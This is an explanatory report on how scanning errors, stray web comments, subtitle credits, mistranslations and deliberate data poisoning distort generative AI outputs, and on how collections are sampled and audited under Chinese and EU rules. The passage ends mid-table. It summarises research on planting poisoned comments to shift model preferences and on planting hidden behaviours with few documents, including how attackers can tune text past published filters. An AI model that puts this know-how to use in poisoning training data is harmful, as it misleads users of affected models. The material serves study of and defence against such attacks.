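# Collection errors, unusual user comments and data poisoning in generative AI: how they skew outputs and how data are checked and cleaned

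## How faulty data and stray comments reach a model's output

Generative AI produces new text, images or speech after training, which fits its internal numbers, called parameters, to existing material. Developers take most of that material from the web, and some of its faults reappear in fluent, confident output. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a language model on Facebook posts claiming that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists during the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. Police had actually charged 24 people over allegedly deliberate fires. After this training, 15 of the model's 36 answers about the fires included claims of arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after the same amount of training on neutral text.

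Ten of the twelve questions in that test didn't mention arson, yet 13 of the 15 assertions came in response to them. The posts made up 1.76% of the training tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes). That is a far larger share than one rumour would normally have in a real collection, so the experiment shows that the mechanism works but not how often it operates in practice.

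### Four routes from data to answer

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer runs a huge collection of text through the model and, at each position, adjusts the parameters so that the token that comes next in the text gets a higher probability. This procedure doesn't check whether the text is true. Yet a developer's report, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), states that much of a model's factual knowledge comes from pretraining and that the gaps it leaves are hard to fill later with limited computing power.

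Readers' comments can enter training data along with the articles they appear under. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. When they replaced the real comments with test comments, about 72% survived the step that reduces a page to plain text. Of the pages whose ordinary comments survived this step, 7.2% also passed the quality filters of one open dataset. Multiplying the three rates gives about 18 pages in every 10,000, so a crawl of a billion pages would carry comments from about 1.8 million pages into training. Other developers' filters may let through more or fewer.

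Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen set of examples that shapes how the model responds. Because the set is small, each bad example has more influence. Fine-tuning on clean data can also weaken the effects of bad pretraining data. Graf and colleagues pretrained models on text with planted comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, comments amounting to 0.1% of the tokens raised the rate at which the model favoured the promoted company by 19.0 percentage points, and only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning on clean data. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, 7.4 of 18.6 points remained. However, fine-tuning is a poor way to teach a model new facts. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* cites evidence that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly at this stage, and that training them until they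 learn these facts can make them invent answers more often.

Preference data record which of two or more answers people liked better. The developer uses them to train the model to give answers like the preferred ones. One careless click does little harm, but a habit that many raters share, such as rewarding a confident tone over a correct answer, can change the style of the model's answers on every subject. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, lists this training stage, along with pretraining and fine-tuning, as a point where an attacker can insert manipulated data.

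All three kinds of training change the parameters, and the change lasts. If a web page is corrected the next day, a model that has already trained on it does not change until someone retrains it. Even retraining may repair only part of the damage. Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capital cities and then had a fixed program choose a capital card from the models' yes-or-no answers. Further training on the truth restored the correct capital when the researchers asked for it directly, but not the choices that depended on it.

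Retrieval affects a model's answers without changing its parameters. When a user asks a question, the system fetches pages or passages and gives them to the model with the question. This is how an AI search answer came to repeat a forum joke about putting glue on pizza. Once the page is corrected, new answers stop repeating the error as soon as the system fetches the new version, unless it is still using a stored copy. Retrieved text can strongly influence answers. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) tested small open models on questions whose answers they had located in the training collection. One model with 1.9 billion parameters answered 19.6% of the Google search questions correctly unaided and 46.8% when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A wrong passage presumably has a similar influence. If a user publishes the faulty answer on a website, the next crawl can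 collect it for pretraining, and then correcting the original page no longer helps.

### Why a handful of documents can decide an answer

If 20 documents in a collection of a billion discuss the year a village bridge opened, and 5 of them repeat the same wrong year, a random inspection is unlikely to find the mistake because only 5 in a billion documents contain it. But a model that learns to predict text approaches the frequencies it saw in similar contexts. For a question about when the bridge opened, the relevant frequency of the wrong year is 5 in 20, or 25%.

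The training arithmetic gives the same number. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that followed. If the model gives the wrong year a probability of q, the average penalty over the 20 documents is −0.25 ln q − 0.75 ln(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.25.

If fifteen more pages copy the mistake, it appears in 20 of the 35 documents that give the year, or 57%. The correct year still appears in the other 15, and the mistake still makes up only 2 in every 100 million documents overall. Ten more copies would have produced a tie. Adding another billion documents about other things would not change the 57%.

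Topics with this little coverage are common. Gu and colleagues searched a training collection of 97 million documents for the answers to two standard sets of questions. They confirmed an answer for roughly two thirds of the questions, and for most of those they found 20 supporting documents or fewer. Their larger models were more than twice as accurate on answers with more than fifty supporting documents as on answers with five or fewer. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports the same dependence on frequency across several languages. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) covers work in which researchers removed the relevant documents before training and performance on those facts dropped, so the link is more than a correlation. The planted company comments fit this pattern. When they made up one token in 100,000, the 1.3-billion-parameter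 model of Graf and colleagues favoured the promoted company in 63.7% of comparisons before any fine-tuning, up from 52.5%. Probably little else in the collection compared the two firms in those terms.

The bridge example simplifies by giving every document equal weight and assuming that the model generalises nothing from other texts. In practice, developers repeat some sources and drop others, and a page about the bridge's engineer may make one of the years implausible. The wording of a question also matters, because a question phrased like a forum post resembles the forum pages more than the encyclopaedia entry.

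The share of mistakes in the data does not carry over directly into the share of wrong answers. A system that always prints the most likely continuation would give the correct year every time if 25% of the data had the wrong year, and the wrong year every time if 57% did. A system that draws at random from its probabilities would be wrong about as often as the data are. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, measured this shift on small models and mathematical problems. When solutions that followed a consistent false rule outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, the model rated the false solution as more probable in 72% of pairs. At 80 to 20, it did so in 90%.

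A model can also give a wrong answer when no document in its training data is wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that pretraining would produce errors even on flawless text. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the expected error rate is at least the fraction of facts that appear only once in the data. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, a model fresh from pretraining should invent at least 20% of them. Cleaning the data cannot remove these errors, and someone who traces a wrong answer back to the data may find no faulty document.

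### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

How much harm a given number of mistakes does depends on whether they agree. Suppose 12 of the 20 bridge documents are wrong. If each gives a different wrong year, the correct one still leads with 40%, against 5% for any rival, and a system that prints the likeliest answer gets it right. If all twelve give the same wrong year, the truth loses by 40 to 60. Random error scatters and can average out; systematic error points one way, so collecting more data from the same source only confirms it. (A system that draws at random from its probabilities would err 60% of the time in both cases, so the averaging helps only where something picks the leader.)

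Krestnikov tested whether training favours the truth beyond this counting effect. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a false one, so a model that only copied frequencies would assign 50% of the probability to the correct solutions. When the errors were scattered, a model with 86 million parameters assigned them 59.0%. When one false rule ran through the whole collection, the figure was 48.8%, and most of the small shortfall came from the false solutions being slightly shorter. Correct solutions did have some advantage over a narrower false rule that affected only the first multiplication in each problem, for reasons Krestnikov could not determine. The largest models in these tests had about 3 billion parameters, well below commercial scale, but the result gives no reason to expect that training will remove a mistake that many sources make in the same way.

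Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, has a systematic fault of writing text for recordings that contain no speech. Its large-v3 version does this for 40.3% of such recordings, according to tests that *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites. The output is often an applause marker or a stock phrase of the kind found in subtitles. The rate varies with the length of the recording, so the way the model generates text seems to be part of the cause, though the training data may also contribute. Such faults can also spread to other models. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that developers trained other recognisers, including Distil-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts.

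Skew here means a systematic departure of outputs from the truth or from fair coverage, and the data biases that cause it need different remedies. Measurement bias arises when recording or labelling distorts the information. For example, Whisper invents more text for speakers who make long pauses, a symptom of the language disorder aphasia, so a collection of its transcripts would misquote those speakers more than others. Better instruments help with this bias. Coverage bias arises when material is missing, and additional sources help with it. *What are the current limitations of generative AI tools?*, library guidance from Britain's NHS, gives the example of material behind a paywall or login, which collections drawn from the open web leave out.

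Historical bias is harder to deal with because the data accurately describe a world that was unfair. If a company hired few women as engineers for forty years, a model that learns from its staff records will tend to write about engineers as men, even though the records are correct. A checker has to decide whether the output should reproduce that pattern, and can't do so by checking the records for accuracy.

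### Five kinds of faulty item, and the word "poisoning"

The single items that a checker has to deal with fall into five kinds, according to how they came about.

| Kind | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collection error | The original is sound, but gathering or converting it does damage | "Vegetative electron microscopy", a nonsense term that a scan helped to create |
| Honest mistake | The writer believes something false | A forum user recalls the wrong year for the bridge |
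| Joke | The writer does not expect readers to believe it | Glue on pizza |
| Spam | Someone posts in bulk to win clicks or sales | The same advertisement under hundreds of articles |
| Deliberate poison | Someone places or alters data so that a model's output changes | Planted comments that praise one carmaker over another |

The same sentence could belong to several rows, since the text alone seldom reveals why somebody wrote it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay falls between the joke and the attack. The company withdrew it after 16 hours because exchanges with trolls had led it to post offensive messages. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes Tay and also troll farms, which mass-produce false content for human readers. If a crawler collects their posts, the effect on a model may match that of poison even though nobody was targeting the model. Such propaganda behaves most like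 spam because its effect depends on volume, which, as the bridge calculation shows, matters most on topics with little other text.

Writers on AI risk disagree about whether data poisoning includes accidental errors. NIST's *data poisoning*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, covers only attacks in which an adversary controls part of the training data. IBM's *Data poisoning risk for AI* (2025) also requires intent, and wrong labels and conflicting information are listed separately in IBM's *Improper data curation risk for AI* (2025). Others use the term more broadly. ISACA's *Subverting AI's Intellect*, an article from a professional association for IT auditors, includes negligent users who add bad data by accident, and the online catalogue PromptRiskDB places dataset poisoning under poor quality control and marks it as unintentional. IC3's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint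 guidance from government agencies, describes poisoning as deliberate but discusses accidental duplicates and statistical bias in its chapter on maliciously modified data.

From here on, data poisoning has its narrower meaning of a deliberate act, and contamination means faults that arrive by accident. The narrower meaning suits data cleaning better because attackers can adapt to a filter. A faulty scanner keeps making the same error after a developer publishes the filter that catches it, but an attacker can run the published filter on a draft and reword the text until it passes. Graf and colleagues assume in their analysis that attackers can do this.

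## Inspecting a collection: provenance records, sampling and legal standards

A crawl or a purchased dataset can hold millions of documents, too many to read, so checkers read a small part and infer the condition of the rest. They first list the sources and record where each item came from. They then divide the collection into parts, draw a random sample from each, and have people judge the samples before accepting, repairing or rejecting each part.

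An inspection starts with a list of sources, because faults tend to be specific to a source. The list may include websites, purchased datasets, archives of scans and the logs of a company's own chatbot. The checker then divides the collection by source, language, date and type of text, since a good average for the whole collection can hide a bad part. Fine divisions take a long time to check, however. Five sources, four languages, five periods and three types make 300 parts, and reading 300 documents from each at one minute per document would take 1,500 hours. A checker with less time has to merge parts that are likely to resemble each other.

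The draw within each part has to be random, because files are often in order of date or website and the first 400 may all come from one site. The draw should also account for document length, because a model trains on tokens and one long book can count as much as hundreds of short comments. If every document has the same chance, the sample will be mostly comments. Drawing passages in proportion to length corrects this.

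The judges need a written definition of a bad item, with examples. They also need to see the text as the model will receive it, next to the original page. Without the original, they can't tell whether an error came from the scan or the writer, and the two kinds of error need different fixes.

Here is an invented collection of 10 million documents, with 400 read from each part.

| Part | Documents | Bad items among 400 | Likely share of bad items | Decision |
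|---|---|---|---|---|
| News archive | 6,000,000 | 2 | 0.1–1.8% | Accept |
| Forum | 2,500,000 | 12 | 1.7–5.2% | Divide by board and sample again |
| Scanned books | 500,000 | 60 | 11.8–18.8% | Repair by repeating the text recognition |
| Advertising directory | 1,000,000 | 140 | 30.5–39.8% | Reject |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which means the method used to calculate them captures the true share in about 95 out of 100 samples. Of the 1,600 documents read, 214 (13.4%) were bad. That figure is too high for the whole collection because the books and the directory made up half of the documents read but are only 15% of the collection. Weighting each part's rate by its share of the collection gives 5.3%.

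The books are worth repairing because the printed originals are sound, but the directory has no better original to restore it from. Rejecting the directory still discards some 600,000 to 700,000 acceptable pages, and if it were the only source in some language, rejecting it would itself create a coverage bias. After a repair, the checker should draw a fresh sample, because whoever made the repair may have tuned it to the examples in the old one.

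### What a provenance record contains

Provenance is the record of where an item came from, when it was collected and what happened to it afterwards. Its main use is to lead from one bad item to the others with the same cause. For that purpose a record should hold:

- the exact origin, such as a web address or an archive and page number, and the name and version of any dataset that passed the item on;
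- the time of collection, since a page may change the next day;
- a hash, which is a short code computed from the content that changes if a single character does;
- the licence or permission;
- every processing step in order, with the software and its version, including text recognition, translation and filtering;
- whether a person or a model wrote the text and, if a model, which one.

Suppose that 55 of the 60 bad scans went through the same version of the recognition software. A checker can search for that version number and find the other suspect scans in minutes, but without it would have to read the books. Records also help show whether sources are independent. If fifteen pages give the same wrong year for a bridge, their dates and addresses may show that fourteen were copied from the fifteenth.

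China has a national standard for pretraining and fine-tuning data that is binding on anyone who claims to follow it. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the standard requires every sample to carry metadata such as its source, web address, dataset name and user identification number. Fine-tuning samples written by a model should also carry the model's version and the time they were acquired. User numbers would let a checker find everything posted by a user who often posts jokes, but they also make the collection more sensitive if it leaks.

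The joint guidance *AI Data Security*, which the American agencies CISA and the NSA published with partners in May 2025, covers how to keep provenance records trustworthy. It recommends a cryptographically signed log that people can add to but cannot silently delete from. It also recommends comparing hashes when data arrive, so that the recipient can discard files that have changed since the supplier listed them. These measures protect against tampering but don't catch a page that was already wrong when the crawler collected it, because its hash will still match. The guidance also tells organisations to check datasets for malicious or inaccurate material before using them, but it is voluntary and sets no sample size or permitted error rate.

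A datasheet explains why a collection exists and what its makers left out, which records of single items don't show. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed this form of documentation in 2018. Its questions cover the dataset's purpose and composition, how people gathered and cleaned it, the uses it suits and who maintains it. Because a datasheet's accuracy depends on what its author knows, a checker should use it to decide where to sample and then check whether the samples match it.

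### How large a sample has to be

If a share p of the documents is bad, a randomly drawn document is sound with probability 1 − p, and n draws are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad document, the checker needs this probability to be no more than 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 1%, that is ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.1, rounded up to 299 documents. The size of the collection hardly matters as long as the sample is a small fraction of it, so 299 documents are enough for a collection of a million or a billion. When p is small, n is close to 3/p, so detecting a fault in one document per thousand requires a sample of about 3,000. Conversely, a checker who reads 1,000 documents and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the collection's documents are bad.

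Two assumptions in the formula often fail. The first is that the draws are independent. Pages on one website share their faults, so 100 pages from each of three websites contain less information than 300 pages from 300 websites. The second is that judges recognise every bad item they see. If they notice only half, the required sample rises from 299 documents to 598. A wrong date in a well-written article is easy to miss, and the measured rate includes only the faults that judges notice.

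Finding one bad item in a collection is easier than estimating the share that is bad. When the true share is 4%, a sample of 300 estimates it to within about 2.2 percentage points, and a sample of 4,000 to within about 0.6. Halving the margin of error requires reading four times as many items.

### Rare faults need a search

In an experiment on deliberate poisoning, 250 bad documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of several sizes. If a collection of 10 million documents contained 250 bad ones, their share would be 0.0025%. A random sample of 4,000 would have only a 9.5% chance of containing at least one, since 1 − (1 − 0.000025)⁴⁰⁰⁰ = 0.095. Raising the chance to 95% would take a sample of about 120,000 documents, or 1,000 hours of reading at half a minute each. That sample would contain about three bad documents on average, and a tired reader could easily put them down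 to chance.

Dividing the collection into parts and sampling each one helps if the bad documents are grouped together. If all 250 came from one forum with 20,000 posts, they would make up 1.25% of it, and a random sample of 239 posts would give the same 95% chance of finding at least one. This works only if the forum is its own part. If it were included in a "social media" part with two million posts, the 250 would be nearly as hard to find as before.

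Searching by topic is even more efficient. In the earlier example of a billion documents, 20 give the year a bridge opened, and 5 of those give the wrong year. A sample of 4,000 documents has about one chance in 50,000 of including any of the five. A search for the bridge's name finds all 20 if they all use that name, and one person can read them in half an hour.

Random samples therefore measure common faults, while finding rare, concentrated ones requires targeted searches by topic and source. Someone has to choose what to search for, and good candidates are subjects where a wrong answer could injure somebody, subjects with few documents, sources that anyone can edit, and answers that users have complained about. For each one, the checker can count the competing claims and look for clusters of similarly worded text that appeared within a few days. Searches also miss paraphrases and text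 in other languages, so a search that finds no faults doesn't prove that the collection has none.

### China's sample sizes and pass marks

The most specific official numbers come from China. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. Before collecting from a source, which can be a domain name, a data supplier or an open dataset, a provider must assess a random sample of its content. If more than 5% is "illegal and unhealthy information", the provider may not collect from that source. The provider must check the data again after collection and may not train on data from any source that exceeds the same limit.

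All remaining data then go through filters. An appendix describes how to test the filtered data. For each type of data, such as text or images, people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must pass. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of the items it checks must pass. The limit for sources can be looser than the final pass rates because the data are filtered in between.

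The sample of 4,000 suits this purpose well. A collection with 3.5% bad items would pass about 96 times in 100, and one with 4.6% only about 4 times in 100. The software check covers far more data, but if the provider uses the same classifier to filter and test the data, the test will miss whatever the filter missed.

The numbers go back to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document that the administration's cybersecurity committee, TC260, released as TC260-003. It had the same 5% limit and two pass marks, but its sample of 4,000 items came from the whole collection. A provider training on text, images, audio and video now needs to sample 16,000. The pass marks have also moved from the main requirements to an appendix marked "for reference", while the 5% limit remains a requirement in the main text.

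The newer standard also requires provenance checks. An assessor picks at least 1,000 items that the provider collected itself, and every one must have records such as timestamps and sources. If they all do, then by the sampling rule above, fewer than about 0.3% of such items are likely to lack a record. The assessor checks another 100 for material whose owners had forbidden collection. If none is found, the share of such material could still be as high as about 3%.

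These marks count only "illegal and unhealthy information", which covers 29 listed risks, including inciting subversion of state power, discrimination, infringement of intellectual property and spreading "false and harmful information". An ordinary factual mistake, such as a wrong opening year for a bridge, would hardly count. Gross conflict with common scientific knowledge is a separate risk, which the standard associates mainly with services such as medical information. The political content is deliberate. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of a draft of the companion standard on training data, explains in a translator's note that "safety" includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A collection can therefore pass with thousands of factual mistakes or fail because it contains accurate political reporting.

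GB/T standards are formally recommendations, but they gain force through the registration of AI services that can influence public opinion. According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, TC260-003 set the criteria for the security assessment that China's rules on generative AI require. A provider could assess itself, but its legal representative and the people responsible for safety and legal review had to sign the report.

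### What the European Union requires

Under Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as given in the European Commission's *Article 10*, the data used to train, validate and test a system must suit its purpose and represent well enough the people and situations it will meet. They must also be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". The article sets no threshold for meeting these requirements. According to *AI Act Explained*, a guide from a software vendor, the Commission's first draft required data free of errors, and the Council added the qualification. The final text does not use the European Parliament's alternative, "appropriately vetted for errors". The Commission's short summary above the article omits the qualification, which makes the duty look stricter than it is. A recital, which helps to interpret the law, extends the standard to labels, according to the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

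The article also requires providers to document the data's origin and preparation, identify gaps, and state what the data are supposed to measure. They must look for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination, and take measures against them. Looking for bias can reveal problems that counting bad items would miss, such as those in the accurate staff records of a company that hired few women as engineers.

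Article 10 applies only to high-risk systems. These are systems for certain uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because many people use it. A firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model is subject to Article 10, even though it may never have seen the pretraining data. In such cases, the Act requires a written agreement that the supplier will give the firm the information and technical access it needs to comply.

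The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The duty applies to systems already on the market by those dates only if their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

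The same regulation changed the rules on checking for bias. Finding out whether a dataset treats ethnic groups differently may require knowing people's ethnicity, information whose use data protection law normally restricts. A new Article 4a allows processing such data when strictly necessary and with safeguards. It now also covers providers of other AI systems and models, but *Art. 4a AI Act* on ai-act-law.eu shows that it does not require them to look for bias.

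Providers of general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind most chatbots, must publish a summary of the training content, even when the model is open source. This rule applies to new models from 2 August 2025 and to those already on the market from 2 August 2027, according to Spain's open-data portal datos.gob.es (2025). Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary must cover every stage of training and name the large public datasets, the crawlers and the period of collection. It must also list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content taken, although smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains. A false or missing summary can bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

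Someone judging data quality can use the summary as a starting point for targeted searches. It can show that a large forum was used in training, but not how much of the data came from it, because developers may keep the exact mix secret. The small websites that can determine an answer about a village bridge will mostly fall outside the top 10%. The summary need not include pages that a system retrieves while answering unless the model also learns from them, although the Commission acknowledges that these pages may significantly influence outputs.

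### A pass mark or a duty of diligence

With a pass mark, two assessors using the same definition should reach nearly the same verdict, and they can calculate how often the test will be wrong. It also gives a small company a clear target. Europe's duty has no pass mark so far. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one harmonised standard, on quality management, has appeared; the rest are still in development. Until they are ready, each provider has to decide for itself what "the best extent possible" requires.

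For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 people who worked with AI in Ireland and Britain. Ten said they had to take other companies' compliance on blind faith, and eleven complained of too much reliance on good faith and assumptions. Two wanted certificates validated with measurements. The group was small and included no machine-learning engineers, but their complaint applies to any duty when outsiders cannot check whether it has been met.

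However, a pass mark encourages people to aim for the number. Suppose 20% of a forum's 10,000 pages are bad. A supplier who bundles them with 90,000 pages of which 1% are bad can sell a dataset with a rate of 2.9%, below China's 5% limit for a source. The mark also counts all bad items equally, though a wrong medicine dose is worse than a rude remark. Small clusters of bad items barely change the score. If the 250 documents discussed earlier were the only bad ones in a collection of 10 million, it would score 99.9975%, while the 96% mark would allow 400,000 bad documents.

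What counts as diligence can depend on how a system will be used. A provider of a medical system can be expected to search for every document about dosage, and a provider of a recruitment tool to compare how the data represent men and women. Neither task can be reduced to a single percentage. But diligence is hard to prove, because a company that searched carefully and one that barely looked can write similar reports.

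The two approaches are compatible, and the sampling arithmetic suggests using them for different kinds of fault. A numerical limit suits common faults, if it is applied to each part of a collection separately so that good parts cannot mask a bad one. For rare faults, a regulator could require a log of the topics and sources searched, the queries used and the documents found. An outside assessor could then repeat some of the searches and add a few the provider had not thought of.

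## Errors made while collecting: scans, captions, translations and gaps

A collection error leaves the original intact, so a checker who finds one can often collect the item again. Finding the error is harder, because damaged text can look like ordinary text. "Vegetative electron microscopy", the name of a technique that doesn't exist, got past reviewers and editors at several scientific journals before a chemist noticed it in 2022.

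### How two columns became a scientific term

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to two papers from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. A two-column page from 1959, which appears in Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, has the "vegetative cell wall" of a bacterium in the left column and "electron microscopy" directly opposite in the right. Software that reads straight across the page gets every letter right but puts the words in the wrong order, joining "vegetative" to "electron microscopy".

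A translation error then produced the same phrase, "vegetative electron microscopy", independently. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a common technique. Two Iranian papers used the false term in English captions and abstracts in 2017 and 2019, so GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, can't have caused those errors. By April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

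It is unclear how much of the later rise came from AI. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, suspected that a model had learned the phrase from the scan and that a network of fraudsters had copied its output. Most of the papers he found had authors from Iran, which also fits repeated mistranslation. When the publisher MDPI corrected one paper, it changed the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy", as expected if the phrase was a mistranslation. Springer Nature retracted another paper over several concerns, including nonstandard phrases. Elsevier first defended the wording as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures" but later issued a correction.

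To find out which models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original papers and checked how they continued the text. GPT-3 consistently produced the false term, but two earlier models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT, did not. In a version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely completions all gave the phrase and were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it. No one seems to have published a repeat of the test on 2026 models, which may have trained on both the additional papers and the news coverage of the mistake.

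The researchers named Common Crawl as the most likely source by comparing what they knew of each model's training data. According to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, this was possible only because OpenAI had listed Common Crawl in its paper on GPT-3. The comparison does not prove that Common Crawl was the source, because GPT-3's data also included book collections that GPT-2's lacked, and GPT-3 has over a hundred times as many parameters, so it may retain rare phrases that a smaller model would not. Proof would require finding the damaged text in the files that OpenAI used, which it has not published. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1044* calls contamination from Common Crawl a possible cause.

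### What a low error rate can hide

The usual measure of text recognition is the character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the length of the correct text. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems on about 10,000 lines of historical English print. TrOCR, a dedicated text recogniser, had an error rate of 1.05%, compared with 0.60% for Qwen, a general model that accepts both images and text.

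Qwen sometimes replaced an old spelling with a regular one, which a spellchecker can't flag because it is a correct word. TrOCR kept the old spellings more faithfully, but its misreadings were more likely to cause errors in the text that followed. Both did worse on short lines, where Qwen got 9.2% of words wrong and TrOCR 15.3%, compared with 2.3% and 3.6% on long lines. Headings, captions and table cells are short, so they are likely to contain more mistakes than the body of a book.

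Vesalainen and colleagues gave both systems single lines already cut from the page, so their test could not detect merged columns. On a page with two columns of 40 lines, the correct reading order has 79 joins between consecutive lines. Software that reads straight across both columns gets all 79 wrong, even if it recognises every line perfectly.

### Subtitle credits in silent recordings

Speech recognisers learn from recordings paired with transcripts, and a transcript can contain words that nobody spoke. OpenAI trained the first Whisper models on 680,000 hours of audio and transcripts from the internet, cut into 30-second segments (Radford, Kim and colleagues, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). Subtitlers often put a credit at the end of their file, where the recording has only music or silence. A model trained on many such segments learns to associate silence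 with credits.

*The Sound of Silence* (Healy, 2025) quotes users who found phrases in Whisper transcripts that nobody had said. In Arabic, Whisper transcribed complete silence as "Translation by Nancy Qunqar". In German it produced a subtitle credit for the broadcaster ZDF, and some Romanian transcripts ended with a reminder to like and subscribe. One user attributed these phrases to the training data without having seen it, but larger tests support that explanation. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński et al., 2025) reports tests on 301,317 recordings without speech. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up 35% of the invented transcripts, and credits to the subtitling community Amara also recurred.

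OpenAI had checked its transcripts in several ways:

- It removed those written entirely in capitals or without commas, because they probably came from another speech recogniser.
- It compared the spoken language with the written one and kept mismatched pairs only as translation examples, when the text was English.
- After training a first model, it ranked the sources by error rate and size, inspected the worst by hand and found many incomplete or badly aligned transcripts.

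A subtitle credit can pass all three checks because a person wrote it, usually in the right language, at the end of an otherwise accurate file. The first check is also less effective now, because Whisper's transcripts include commas and capitals and would pass as human work.

People who use Whisper can reduce the amount of text it invents without retraining it. On speech with added noise, Barański and colleagues measured a word error rate of 104.8% (the rate can exceed 100% because invented words count as errors). Using a good speech detector to remove the parts of the audio without speech lowered the rate to 8.0%. Deleting repeated text and known false phrases from the transcript instead lowered it to 17.1%, and using both methods lowered it to 6.5%. The phrase list had to leave out "thank you", the most common invention, because people often say it.

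*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* argues that deleting invented transcripts from Whisper's output before training a new recogniser on it only hides the fault, because the new model then gets almost no examples in which the correct transcript is empty. Adding such examples on their own can make a model omit real speech. One Malay version of Whisper, trained partly on audio without speech, wrote words on 16.7% of silent clips, compared with 61.9% for large-v3. But it recovered only 41.1% of stock phrases that were actually spoken, compared with 69.8% for large-v3.

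The paper's fix combines clips that have empty transcripts with synthetic speech of the stock phrases. The best model wrote words for 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases. But it still wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings without speech, and its average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%, problems that a test on silent clips alone would have missed.

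### Captions that belong to another picture

Image generators learn from pictures paired with text, often the descriptions that web pages provide for blind readers. The pairing goes wrong when a site uses the same placeholder text for every photo, or when a script skips one item in a list and every picture after that gets its neighbour's caption.

These faults have different effects. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) distinguishes mismatched sentence pairs by whether the source or the translation repeats. The same distinction applies to captions. A shifted list gives each picture a different wrong caption, so the mistakes mostly don't reinforce one another. But a placeholder such as "summer sale" under 10,000 photos of shoes repeatedly links that phrase to shoes, and a model may come to draw them whenever a prompt mentions a summer sale.

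A caption can also be accurate and still train a model to make errors. Many transcripts in Whisper's training data gave the speaker's name, which a listener can rarely work out from 30 seconds of audio. During development, the models produced plausible names that were almost always wrong. Radford and colleagues fixed this by briefly training the models further on transcripts without names. The equivalent for pictures would be to remove caption details that nobody could see in the image, such as the photographer's name.

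A checker can first sort captions by how many different pictures share them, which brings placeholders to the top. Software that scores how well a caption fits a picture can find shifted lists. If the captions on a page consistently fit the next picture better than their own, moving them by one place repairs the whole page. Deleting every low-scoring pair is riskier, because the software was usually trained on web captions too. It may give high scores to common mistakes and low scores to sound captions in languages it handles poorly.

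### Machine translations taken for native text

Developers who want text in a small language often use whatever text a web crawl has labelled as that language. *MameLoshnLM* (Katz, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) audited the Yiddish part of mC4, a filtered version of Common Crawl that covers 101 languages.

| What the "Yiddish" pages were | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Text from known Yiddish sources | 60,587 | 42.2% |
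| Machine translations | 42,765 | 29.8% |
| Hebrew mistaken for Yiddish | 31,485 | 21.9% |
| Fragments, mixed pages and small uncatalogued sources | 8,871 | 6.2% |

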